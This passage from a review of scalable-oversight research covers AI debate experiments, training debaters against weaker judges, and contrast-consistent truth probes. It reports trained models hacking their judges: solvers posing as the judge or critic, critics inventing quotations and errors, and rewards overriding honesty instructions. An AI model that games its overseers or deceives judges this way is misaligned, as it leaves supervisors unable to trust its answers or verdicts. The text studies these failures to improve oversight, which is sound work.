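| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
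| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no capability gap. The two judges in the middle are the best test of such a gap. One of them showed a small gain, with a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence with four judges tested. On the questions with images, debate made no clear difference.

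Debate did beat consultancy on the text tasks without a hidden text, as it had on QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is easy for debate to win, because their consultant also argued for the wrong answer half the time. So they added a version in which the consultant argues for its own answer. They also added a matching version of debate, in which one debater chooses its side and the other must oppose it.

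When free to choose its answer, the stronger model was right on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. A judge who agreed with everything it said would score 84% and catch none of its mistakes. The judges in consultancy came close to this, as they were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate they caught many more of the errors, but they also rejected some correct answers. Catching errors may matter more for training than the average score, since a judge who approves every mistake teaches the model to repeat them.

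The researchers also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. Twelve concerned short logic problems with every premise in view. In 11 of these, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning. A judge can hardly fail this way when the decisive evidence is a labelled quote.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that training models to judge debates might improve the results, because developers train models to answer questions directly and few have had practice at judging. They also found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges, but the effect was smaller than on QuALITY and hardly visible on the tasks without a hidden text.

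### When a critic is worth hearing

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* revisited the problem in 2026 with newer models and harder tasks. One model writes a solution, and an equally strong critic says whether it agrees. Both then comment for two rounds before a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy baseline has no critic, and the first model just defends its own work.

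The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
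| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything scores 60% on accuracy but only 37.5% on macro-F1. The measure suits a study of supervision because it penalizes a judge who never objects. It can also exaggerate a gain that comes from objecting more often. However, the researchers have since reported that plain accuracy rose too, by about 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings.

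Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart, and the judge checked less once a critic was present, summarizing the critic's opinion as if it were evidence. The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge did not explain the pattern. The pair of gpt-oss models had nearly the same gap as the first pair in the table but gained almost nothing from debate.

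The researchers treat this condition as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. Neither part of the condition held in the pairings that failed, so nobody can say which part matters more. Still, the gains are substantial even with nothing hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues had looked for such gains and found hardly any.

However, the format is less adversarial than the original game. The critic may agree with the solution and is never assigned a falsehood to defend, so it is more like a second reviewer than an opponent who gains from a mistake. The judge also gets objections it can test, such as an input that makes the program fail or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. The exchange again added no measurable benefit, since a single critique without rebuttals was about as useful as the full debate.

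### Two experts who disagree

Graduate-level science questions are harder to settle with a quick test. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 cases from three sets of expert exam questions where two strong models gave different answers and one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Unlike the debaters in most studies, each strong model argued for an answer it had reached itself.

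| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts who argue separately | 57.0% |
| Experts who try to agree | 62.1% |

Judges' accuracy more than doubled with debate, mostly because they learned from the debate which two of the several options to consider. Guessing between those two would score 50%, so on average the judges got nothing from the debates beyond this shortlist. They did better when the same two experts made their cases without responding to each other.

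Results varied across question sets. GPT-4o-mini reached 64% and 69% with debate on one set of science questions, slightly more than with separate arguments. On the hardest set, neither judge got above 45% with debate.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that "information asymmetry is a poor proxy for capability asymmetry." Their results support this, but they were also arguing for their own method, the last row of the table, in which the experts look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. They acknowledge that this method depends on honest experts. The judges accepted the experts' agreed answer almost every time, so two systems that agreed on a lie would nearly always convince the judge. Always siding with the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the methods, but a real judge would have to know which expert was better. With stronger judges,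 debate scored a few points higher than the researchers' own method.

### People who lack the facts

All the judges discussed since Khan and colleagues' study have been models. The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as exascale computers and lab-grown embryo models. Participants picked the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. There was no hidden text and there were no verified quotes, and participants were told not to look anything up.

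One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In the true one, the United States banned such flights, restricting an existing market. In the false one, it paid for exploratory research and gave up. The researchers required the debater with the false statement to stick to a broader false story, in which nobody has built an aircraft that flies reliably at supersonic speed. The opponent could point out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The liar replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

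The study had 507 participants in five conditions. The main debate result comes from 92 of them, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser that argued for one of the two statements. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence also rose after debate, but by less, from 58 to 68.

The starting score is below 50% because many participants had mistaken ideas about the topic. Before asking the specific question, the researchers asked a more general one, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They wanted about half the participants in each condition to get the general question wrong, but they didn't recruit people for their errors. The split was fairly even, and where it wasn't, the researchers randomly dropped responses from the larger group.

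| General belief before the debate | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Most of the improvement came from people who started with a false belief, and these people were still wrong more often than right after the debate. The group's overall accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but random guessing between the two statements would have raised it to about 50%. Of the 92 people, 53 were right at the end, only seven more than half. The 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 68%, so the final score alone isn't enough to show that the group did better than chance.

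The changes of mind are better evidence. Of the 23 people who switched, 19 moved from the false statement to the true one. If they had switched at random, about 13 or 14 would have moved in that direction, since more people started out wrong. So the debates probably did more than make people guess again.

The size of the difference is uncertain. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither gain was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the consultancy group started ten points higher and so had less room to improve, and a nine-point difference at the end could easily arise by chance between groups of this size.

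Carro and colleagues found that judges' confidence could help a supervisor choose which verdicts to act on. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, 61.3% of answers were correct, compared with 74.0% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more. However, acting only on confident verdicts would mean discarding many verdicts, and a persuasive liar might also raise judges' confidence.

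These participants scored far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is the missing quote checker, because a reader who has never heard of Concorde has only the debaters' word for it. The studies also differ in their judges, questions and debaters, so the whole difference can't be attributed to quotes. The gap between debaters and judges is still mostly one of information. Carro and colleagues describe the questions as simple in structure and hard only for people who lack the facts. An encyclopedia would have closed most of that gap, but it wouldn't do the same for a judge facing a superhuman argument.

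The model judges posed a different problem because most of them already knew the facts. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before the debate and 90.4% after. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of a statistically significant drop, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges are weaker than the debaters, as the title says, but several knew much more about the questions than the human judges did. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief and to give it up if the arguments were good enough. A model may interpret these instructions as contradictory, so its failure to change its answer is weak evidence of how it would treat a belief of its own.

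Rahman and colleagues had run a similar experiment in 2025 with claims about COVID-19 and climate change, also comparing people with mainstream beliefs and sceptics. By Carro and colleagues' account, debate improved people's accuracy by less in that study, but its participants were more accurate to begin with. People probably also hold firmer views on a pandemic they lived through than on mirror molecules. Rahman and colleagues' model judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and those with an assigned personality did better than people. Carro and colleagues, however, found no such advantage for debate with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge.

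### When the gap grows

A capability gap between two existing models is small compared with the one the proposal was written for, so the trend matters as much as the level. The 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which found that oversight succeeds less often as the supervised system grows stronger, used four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured the gap in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. On the usual scale, the stronger player's chance of winning is

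1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

which gives 50% for equals and about 91% for a gap of 400 points.

The decline in all four games counts against the theory that only the debaters' ability matters once the judge passes some threshold of competence. Perhaps the models in these games were below that threshold. Kenton and colleagues' results only partly fit that explanation. The weakest judge gained nothing from debate, but the two more capable judges, still weaker than the debaters, gained little either. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best in a middle range, where the judge has something to learn from the debaters and can still follow them. They call this tentative because they didn't deliberately vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters. If they are right, debate would work less well with a superhuman debater, because the judge would struggle to follow it.

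Persuasion is one way the gap could do harm. In a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. This is a problem for consultancy, where nobody argues against the persuader, and it makes the early successes with human debaters a poorer guide to debates between machines. Debate could still work, since both sides would be equally persuasive and the result depends on whether persuasive skill helps the honest side more. It did on QuALITY, but on questions without a hidden text, the honest side's advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

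### Which results survive without the text

The large improvement over an unaided judge doesn't hold in general. It came mainly from giving the judge missing information through a channel that a liar couldn't corrupt. The narrower finding that does hold is that a judge who hears a critic or an opponent is less likely to approve a wrong answer than one who hears only the author's defence, provided the judge can check the objection.

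That condition would explain why debate did well with verified quotes, failing programs and broken grids, and poorly with expert science questions. It also fits the counting game in the original proposal, where the dispute comes down to dividing 15 by 3. No study has tested the condition directly, but one could keep the questions and debaters fixed and vary only how easily the judge can check the decisive claim.

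There is even less evidence that the back-and-forth of debate helps. Removing the later rounds made no clear difference on QuALITY, on Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks, or on the programming problems and puzzles. In theory, those rounds let a weak judge settle questions far beyond her own ability, but the experiments so far have mostly measured how much a second opinion helps her.

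## Does debate still help once debaters are trained to win?

The original proposal depends on training debaters to win, which the experiments in the previous section left out. This training might teach a model to open with good answers, but it might also teach judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors. A model that is only instructed to argue can't learn either behavior.

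The first experiments to train debaters still used stories the judge could not read. Radhakrishnan (2023, an Anthropic progress update) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate two-option questions from QuALITY. Carro and colleagues report that Arnesen and colleagues' training made the judge more accurate.

But both projects assigned the sides, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. Irving and colleagues, under the heading "No one is forced to lie," wanted the players to choose what to argue for. This choice matters because users would rely on the opening answer. A model that never picks its own answer may learn to argue better, but nobody can tell whether its answers have improved. Training also rewards it for every successful lie. In the 2026 experiments, a model proposes its own answer, and the researchers measure how often it is right.

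### Harsh critics and better answers

Wells and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, on competition mathematics. One copy proposed a solution, another criticized it, and a much smaller judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, accepted or rejected the solution. For comparison, they trained one proposer with the judge but no critic, and another whose reward came from the correct answers.

Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the small judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on correct answers. But the judge's verdicts got worse. In the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject far more correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes the critic called a solution correct in its first turn, then attacked the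 solution in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving under a judge that was getting worse. The training method helps to explain it. The proposer makes eight attempts at each problem, and an attempt counts as good if it earns more than the average of the eight. Let a be the chance that the judge accepts a right solution, b the chance that it accepts a wrong one, and p the share of attempts that are right. A right attempt then beats the average by

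(a − b)(1 − p)

so training favours right answers as long as a is larger than b. Suppose that harsh criticism lowers a from 90% to 50% and b from 40% to 10%. If 80% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 58%. But the difference between a and b only shrinks from 50 points to 40, and the proposer still has a good reason to be right.

Hacking by the proposer is more dangerous. If the proposer learns to make wrong solutions look right, b rises towards a and the incentive to be right disappears.

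The experiment was small, and the published curves come from a single random seed. The researchers had also put more work into the prompts for debate than for the version without a critic. When they used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, they could no longer tell the methods apart, because that judge was almost perfect from the start. They blamed the critic's behaviour on the game's rules, which always reward the critic for getting a solution rejected and give it the last word.

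### Selecting winners without training

Arcadia Alignment's selection method, described earlier, is a cheaper way to find out what the pressure to win does. For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, for the longest debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500.

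The group then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n of its N solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and submitted the one the judge liked best. If r is a solution's rank, counting from the worst, the chance of submitting it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With ten random draws from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being drawn at least once, compared with 2% for a single draw. The critic likewise draws several critiques and selects the one that hurts the proposer most. Researchers can increase the number of draws, n, for one player without changing the other, which is hard to do in ordinary training.

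Without a critic, selection on programming problems produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on programming problems and formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but worsened results on proofs. On proofs, the proposer gained more from extra time to think than from a debate of the same length.

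Selecting the most effective critiques produced no detectable improvement on average. This challenges the rationale for debate, which is supposed to work because the opponent is trying to win. If an ordinary critic is just as good, developers could have a fixed model review each answer instead of running a debate.

But this null result is weak. The main analysis used only 28 questions, and its estimates became noisier as the selection grew stronger. The proposer may not have been under enough pressure for a better critic to matter. Selection also works on one question at a time, so, unlike a long training run, it can't discover a trick that fools the judge on every question.

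### A weaker judge in the training loop

The most thorough test so far is the August 2026 study in which Kenton and colleagues trained debaters at Google DeepMind. Its game has four steps:

1. Alice receives a mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. Bob, who also reasons privately, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads the problem, solution and critique, and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
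4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, r. Bob's is 1 − r.

One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model plays both Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each, and learns from both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is not trained. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. In the baseline, Alice faces the judge alone.

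In the baseline, Alice soon learned to hack the judge by inserting comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob in the game, Alice didn't learn to impersonate anyone, and the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

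| What Alice trained on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, without Bob | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts, with Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap. This is the same measure that Burns and colleagues used for weak supervision:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

The percentage reflects a gain of only two points, and it is imprecise. It would be about 23% if debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval. The researchers had three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits and instructions, and only one run on correct answers. They calculate a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

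More importantly, debate's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. The researchers found each peak using the correct answers. A developer who uses an AI judge because they have no correct answers to check against can't do that, and the baseline's rising reward would give them a reason to keep training. Comparing peaks therefore favors the baseline, because it assumes that someone knows when to stop.

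Some of the stability may have come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. Smaller updates could delay judge hacking even without a useful critic. However, matches between early and late versions of the players suggest that both had mostly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy held up after that. Training the baseline for longer with the same slow updates would help settle this.

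In preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the baseline, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment's results suggest the opposite. One possible explanation is that, over a long training run, Alice learns tricks that work on many problems, and a fixed critic never learns to answer them. Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues makes this more plausible. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. This may be because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while the mathematics needed varies somewhat.

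### Why Bob needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob soon won on almost every problem, having learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues then penalized critiques that went over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the game became stable. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

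The two training experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. Wells and colleagues found that judge hacking got worse under debate, while Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced it. But the hacking Wells and colleagues described was a critic getting good solutions rejected, and Kenton and colleagues saw the same thing until they limited the words of their critic, Bob. The reduction they report is relative to a baseline in which Alice got bad solutions accepted.

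Kenton and colleagues' explanation is that Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy for the model. Easy problems probably change the critic's incentives. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic who objects only to real mistakes can win at most 10% of the time, and every further win has to come from misleading the judge. On harder problems, honest criticism wins more often. Wells and colleagues' critics could also write much longer turns, of up to 768 tokens (several hundred words). No experiment has separated these explanations.

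The 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error, and obfuscated arguments are hard to answer at any length. Developers would notice a critic that won every debate, even if they didn't know the right answers, but they might miss one that exploited the judge more selectively.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge faster than the normal one. Adding Bob as a critic slowed the decline in her accuracy, and letting her reply to him slowed it further. With both Bob and replies, her accuracy almost matched what she had achieved against the normal judge with Bob but no replies.

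This is some of the first evidence that a longer exchange can help. In earlier experiments without training, removing the later rounds made little difference, though *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the programming and puzzle experiments, left open whether rebuttals might matter during training. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from the extra round with the normal judge.

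The debates that produced these results were often dishonest. Against the handicapped judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and she replied in capital letters with her own accusations. Alice's answers improved, but the debates did not reach the truthful equilibrium that Irving and colleagues had hoped for. Better answers may be enough if users only want her answer, but the dishonesty is a poor sign for tasks where they would also need to rely on the arguments.

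### Training against instructions to mislead

To test whether debate could correct a badly behaved model, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first she obeyed, and occasionally revealed this by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, she began solving the problems correctly and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This also happened without Bob, but with the normal judge, debate again did more than training without him to prevent the later decline in accuracy.

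The experiment shows that a reward can override an instruction when being right is the easier way to win. It doesn't show that debate would remove a goal that a model learned in training and could hide. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. Alice's instruction was only text in her prompt, and she gave enough right answers for training to reinforce them. A model that was exploration hacking would avoid giving those answers.

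The reward also overrode an instruction to be honest. The standard prompt called Bob an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm that a solution was right if he found no serious flaw. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded and ended up raising the same petty objections as a Bob prompted to attack. A developer can't count on a prompt to keep a critic honest if the reward favours something else. When the researchers told Bob to mislead the handicapped judge, he invented arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept believing him.

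A separate experiment kept Alice's solutions fixed and tested whether Bob could become a better critic when trained using the correct answers. He learned to assess solutions reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether they were right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or may change too rarely in response to his critiques.

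Debate's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. To refute a lie, a critic must find the flaw and convince the judge that it is one. In this experiment, convincing the judge seems to have been harder.

### An eight-point gap

The debate-trained model scored 74.7%, only eight points above the judge's own 66.7%. Before training, the model was slightly worse than the judge. The judge could therefore have solved most problems itself and compared its answers with Alice's, which a person judging a superhuman debater could rarely do.

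Handicapping the judge widened the gap, but mostly by taking away the judge's time to think. This handicap resembles the time limit that Bowman and colleagues put on readers of QuALITY, but more time would not let a judge follow a system whose reasoning is beyond it.

The test by Kenton and colleagues was harder than the original game in one respect. Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, but Kenton and colleagues told the judge to consider only whether Alice's final answer was right. Her answer might be correct even if Bob finds a mistake in her reasoning, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. This removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, so the game might work better if the judge could rule on the reasoning.

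Kenton and colleagues list several other ways their setup differs from a human judging a superhuman system. A judge can often tell a sound step from a merely persuasive one in mathematics, but may not be able to do so with research plans or value judgments. The judge and debaters also have similar architectures and training data, and a human judge may make different kinds of mistakes.

They reply that the similarity may be realistic. Developers could use each generation of models to judge the next, with a modest gap at every step. This is plausible, if only because people are too slow to supply the verdicts. Wells and colleagues also expect that developers may want to use their most capable models as judges, after checking them against human judgment where possible.

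If each model judges the next, developers need every judge in the chain to be trustworthy. Kenton and colleagues tested only one step, and they treated the judge, a frozen existing model, as one that made mistakes but had no aims of its own. In a real chain, the second model would train on the first one's judgments, including its mistakes, and then judge the third. Related models may also miss the same errors, so a mistake could pass through several generations unnoticed. Researchers could test a longer chain with existing models and mathematics problems. They would train a debater, make it the judge of a stronger one and repeat this a few times to see whether accuracy holds up or errors accumulate.

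### Where the judge goes wrong

Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asks whether the hacking depends on the gap between the two or just on how good the judge is. He trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school word problems against frozen judges, without critics.

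He measured the judges' quality by AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The last column of the table shows how much more often each judge accepted the smaller model's wrong answers after training, where 0% means no more often than before and 100% means it accepted them all.

| Judge | AUROC before training | How far training fooled it |
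|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 98% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 37% |

With the OLMo-2 1B judge, the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. Even the best judge in the table missed simple errors. It accepted a solution in which the larger model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A critic could have corrected that in one line, which favours debate.

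To separate the two explanations, Wang compared the smaller model under a 3-billion-parameter judge with the larger model under a 7-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge was six times the size of its model, while the larger judge was about five times the size of its model. If the size gap were decisive, the smaller judge should have been harder to fool, but its model fooled it 3.5 times sooner and about twice as much. A second pair gave a similar result.

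This suggests that developers should worry about the judge's own quality as well as the gap, but twelve combinations of model and judge are too few to separate the two statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it solved the problems about as well, so the study provides little evidence about the case debate was designed for. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. Wang checked the results, but they deserve an independent replication.

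A judge that is almost always right can still give the wrong verdict in a debate, because the players choose what it has to decide. In the counting game from the original proposal, suppose the judge correctly classifies every number below a million except 91 (7 × 13), which it believes is prime. Alice gives the correct count of primes and splits it honestly across smaller ranges, but Bob keeps choosing the range that contains 91 until the judge rules against her. Bob finds this error every time, although a random spot check would hit it only once in a million tries.

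According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata made a general version of this argument in 2026. They showed that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and called for solutions. They also argued that a debate protocol must hold up on the worst claims an opponent could steer the debate towards, so performing well on average is not enough. In the counting game, Alice could avoid losing by showing the judge that 7 × 13 = 91, but the danger is greater where no such quick demonstration exists.

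UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes changing the procedure that a debate is meant to imitate, as a partial solution. The procedure's designers can decide when to consult people, whether to show them counterarguments and how to train them as judges.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest a jury of diverse judges. If three judges each make a mistake 20% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and a trained debater would learn to exploit those shared mistakes. When Carro and colleagues tried juries, giving confident people more weight raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but panels of AI judges brought no significant gain. Their debaters had no training against the jury. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, all eight votes came from the same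 model, so averaging them reduced the model's random errors but not its systematic ones.

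## Do truth probes measure what a model knows?

Debaters trained to win learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Truth probes offer a way around this problem. A probe reads the model's activations, so it might work even when the model's answer would mislead a person. But a probe finds whatever pattern fits the examples its designers give it. That pattern may reflect what the model knows, or something else that happens to match the truth on those examples.

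### Using consistency in place of answers

Most probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the label-free method on which Burns based his alignment plan. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right answers to a clear question. It works like this:

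1. The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. They feed both versions to a language model and record its activations at the end of each.
3. They normalize the activations. From each "Yes" version they subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions, and they do the same for "No".
4. A simple probe turns the activations for each version into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the version is true.
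5. Training adjusts the probe until the two numbers for each question are consistent and confident.

Without the third step, the probe could give 1 to everything ending in "Yes" and 0 to everything ending in "No". Its outputs would be perfectly consistent but useless for distinguishing true statements from false ones.

Let p⁺ be the probe's number for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its number for the "No" version. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

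consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first loss, which measures consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, it is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. A probe that always gives 0.5 also has a consistency loss of zero. The second loss discourages this solution because it is 0.25 for such a probe. The answer to a question is "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

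Neither loss uses the correct answers. The losses also don't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", because a probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets them all right. For their evaluation, the researchers chose whichever reading of the scale scored higher on the test questions. They used the correct answers only for this binary choice, and they outlined a way to make it without them.

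They tested CCS on six language models and ten question sets, on subjects from film reviews to common sense. The averages below leave out one model because it had already been trained on nine of the ten sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with the two answers balanced | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% |

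The models date from 2022 or earlier, and a four-point gain over the balanced answers is modest. People were excited because a probe could be more accurate than the model's own answers without using any labels for what was true.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrong answers to other questions. This didn't affect most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same prompts, going from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests the model still knew the answers it had stopped giving. But starting with correct answers had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model rather than encouraged it to be wrong. The result also depended on which activations they used, and CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with those from the part of UnifiedQA that produces its output.

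A simpler method did nearly as well, averaging 70.1%. It takes the difference between the activations for the two versions of each question and uses a standard technique, principal component analysis (PCA), to find the direction in which these differences vary most. It doesn't check whether probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency requirement that gave CCS its name and rationale apparently raised the average by about one percentage point.

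### A proof that anything can pass

The argument for CCS was that few features of a language model besides truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of a question can also be consistent in this way.

Take a silly feature, such as whether the question begins with the letter A. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

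p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore gets a perfect score by answering every question with h. For example, it answers "yes" to "Are cats mammals?" because of the A in "Are".

A second theorem starts from any existing probe, including one that has found the truth. By flipping its outputs on suitable questions, one can turn it into a detector of any other feature without changing its loss. (This proof uses a slightly corrected form of the confidence loss.)

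The theorems show that such probes exist in theory. A real CCS probe is a linear function of the activations, so it can detect the letter A only if the model represents something like it linearly. The proofs don't show that training would favor that feature over truth, but they remove the reason to expect the probe to find truth. Which feature it finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations, and this has to be determined by experiment.

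### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiments mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The task in the first experiment was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Before this change, CCS and two similar methods judged the reviews well. Afterwards their accuracy fell to chance, and they often sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Some CCS training runs separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly and others did not, though the runs differed only in the probe's random starting values.

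Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the researchers next used an opinion as the distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, then attributed to her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With an instruction-tuned version of another model, T5, this happened only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

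In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the text in question. Her earlier answers showed that she always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes misclassified company texts, as Alice would have, but did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly still gave the right topic.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results don't establish that the probes had found Alice's beliefs. In the experiment where the prompt stated her opinion, a probe could get the same score by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" after "Alice thinks it is" matched the one at the end of the prompt.

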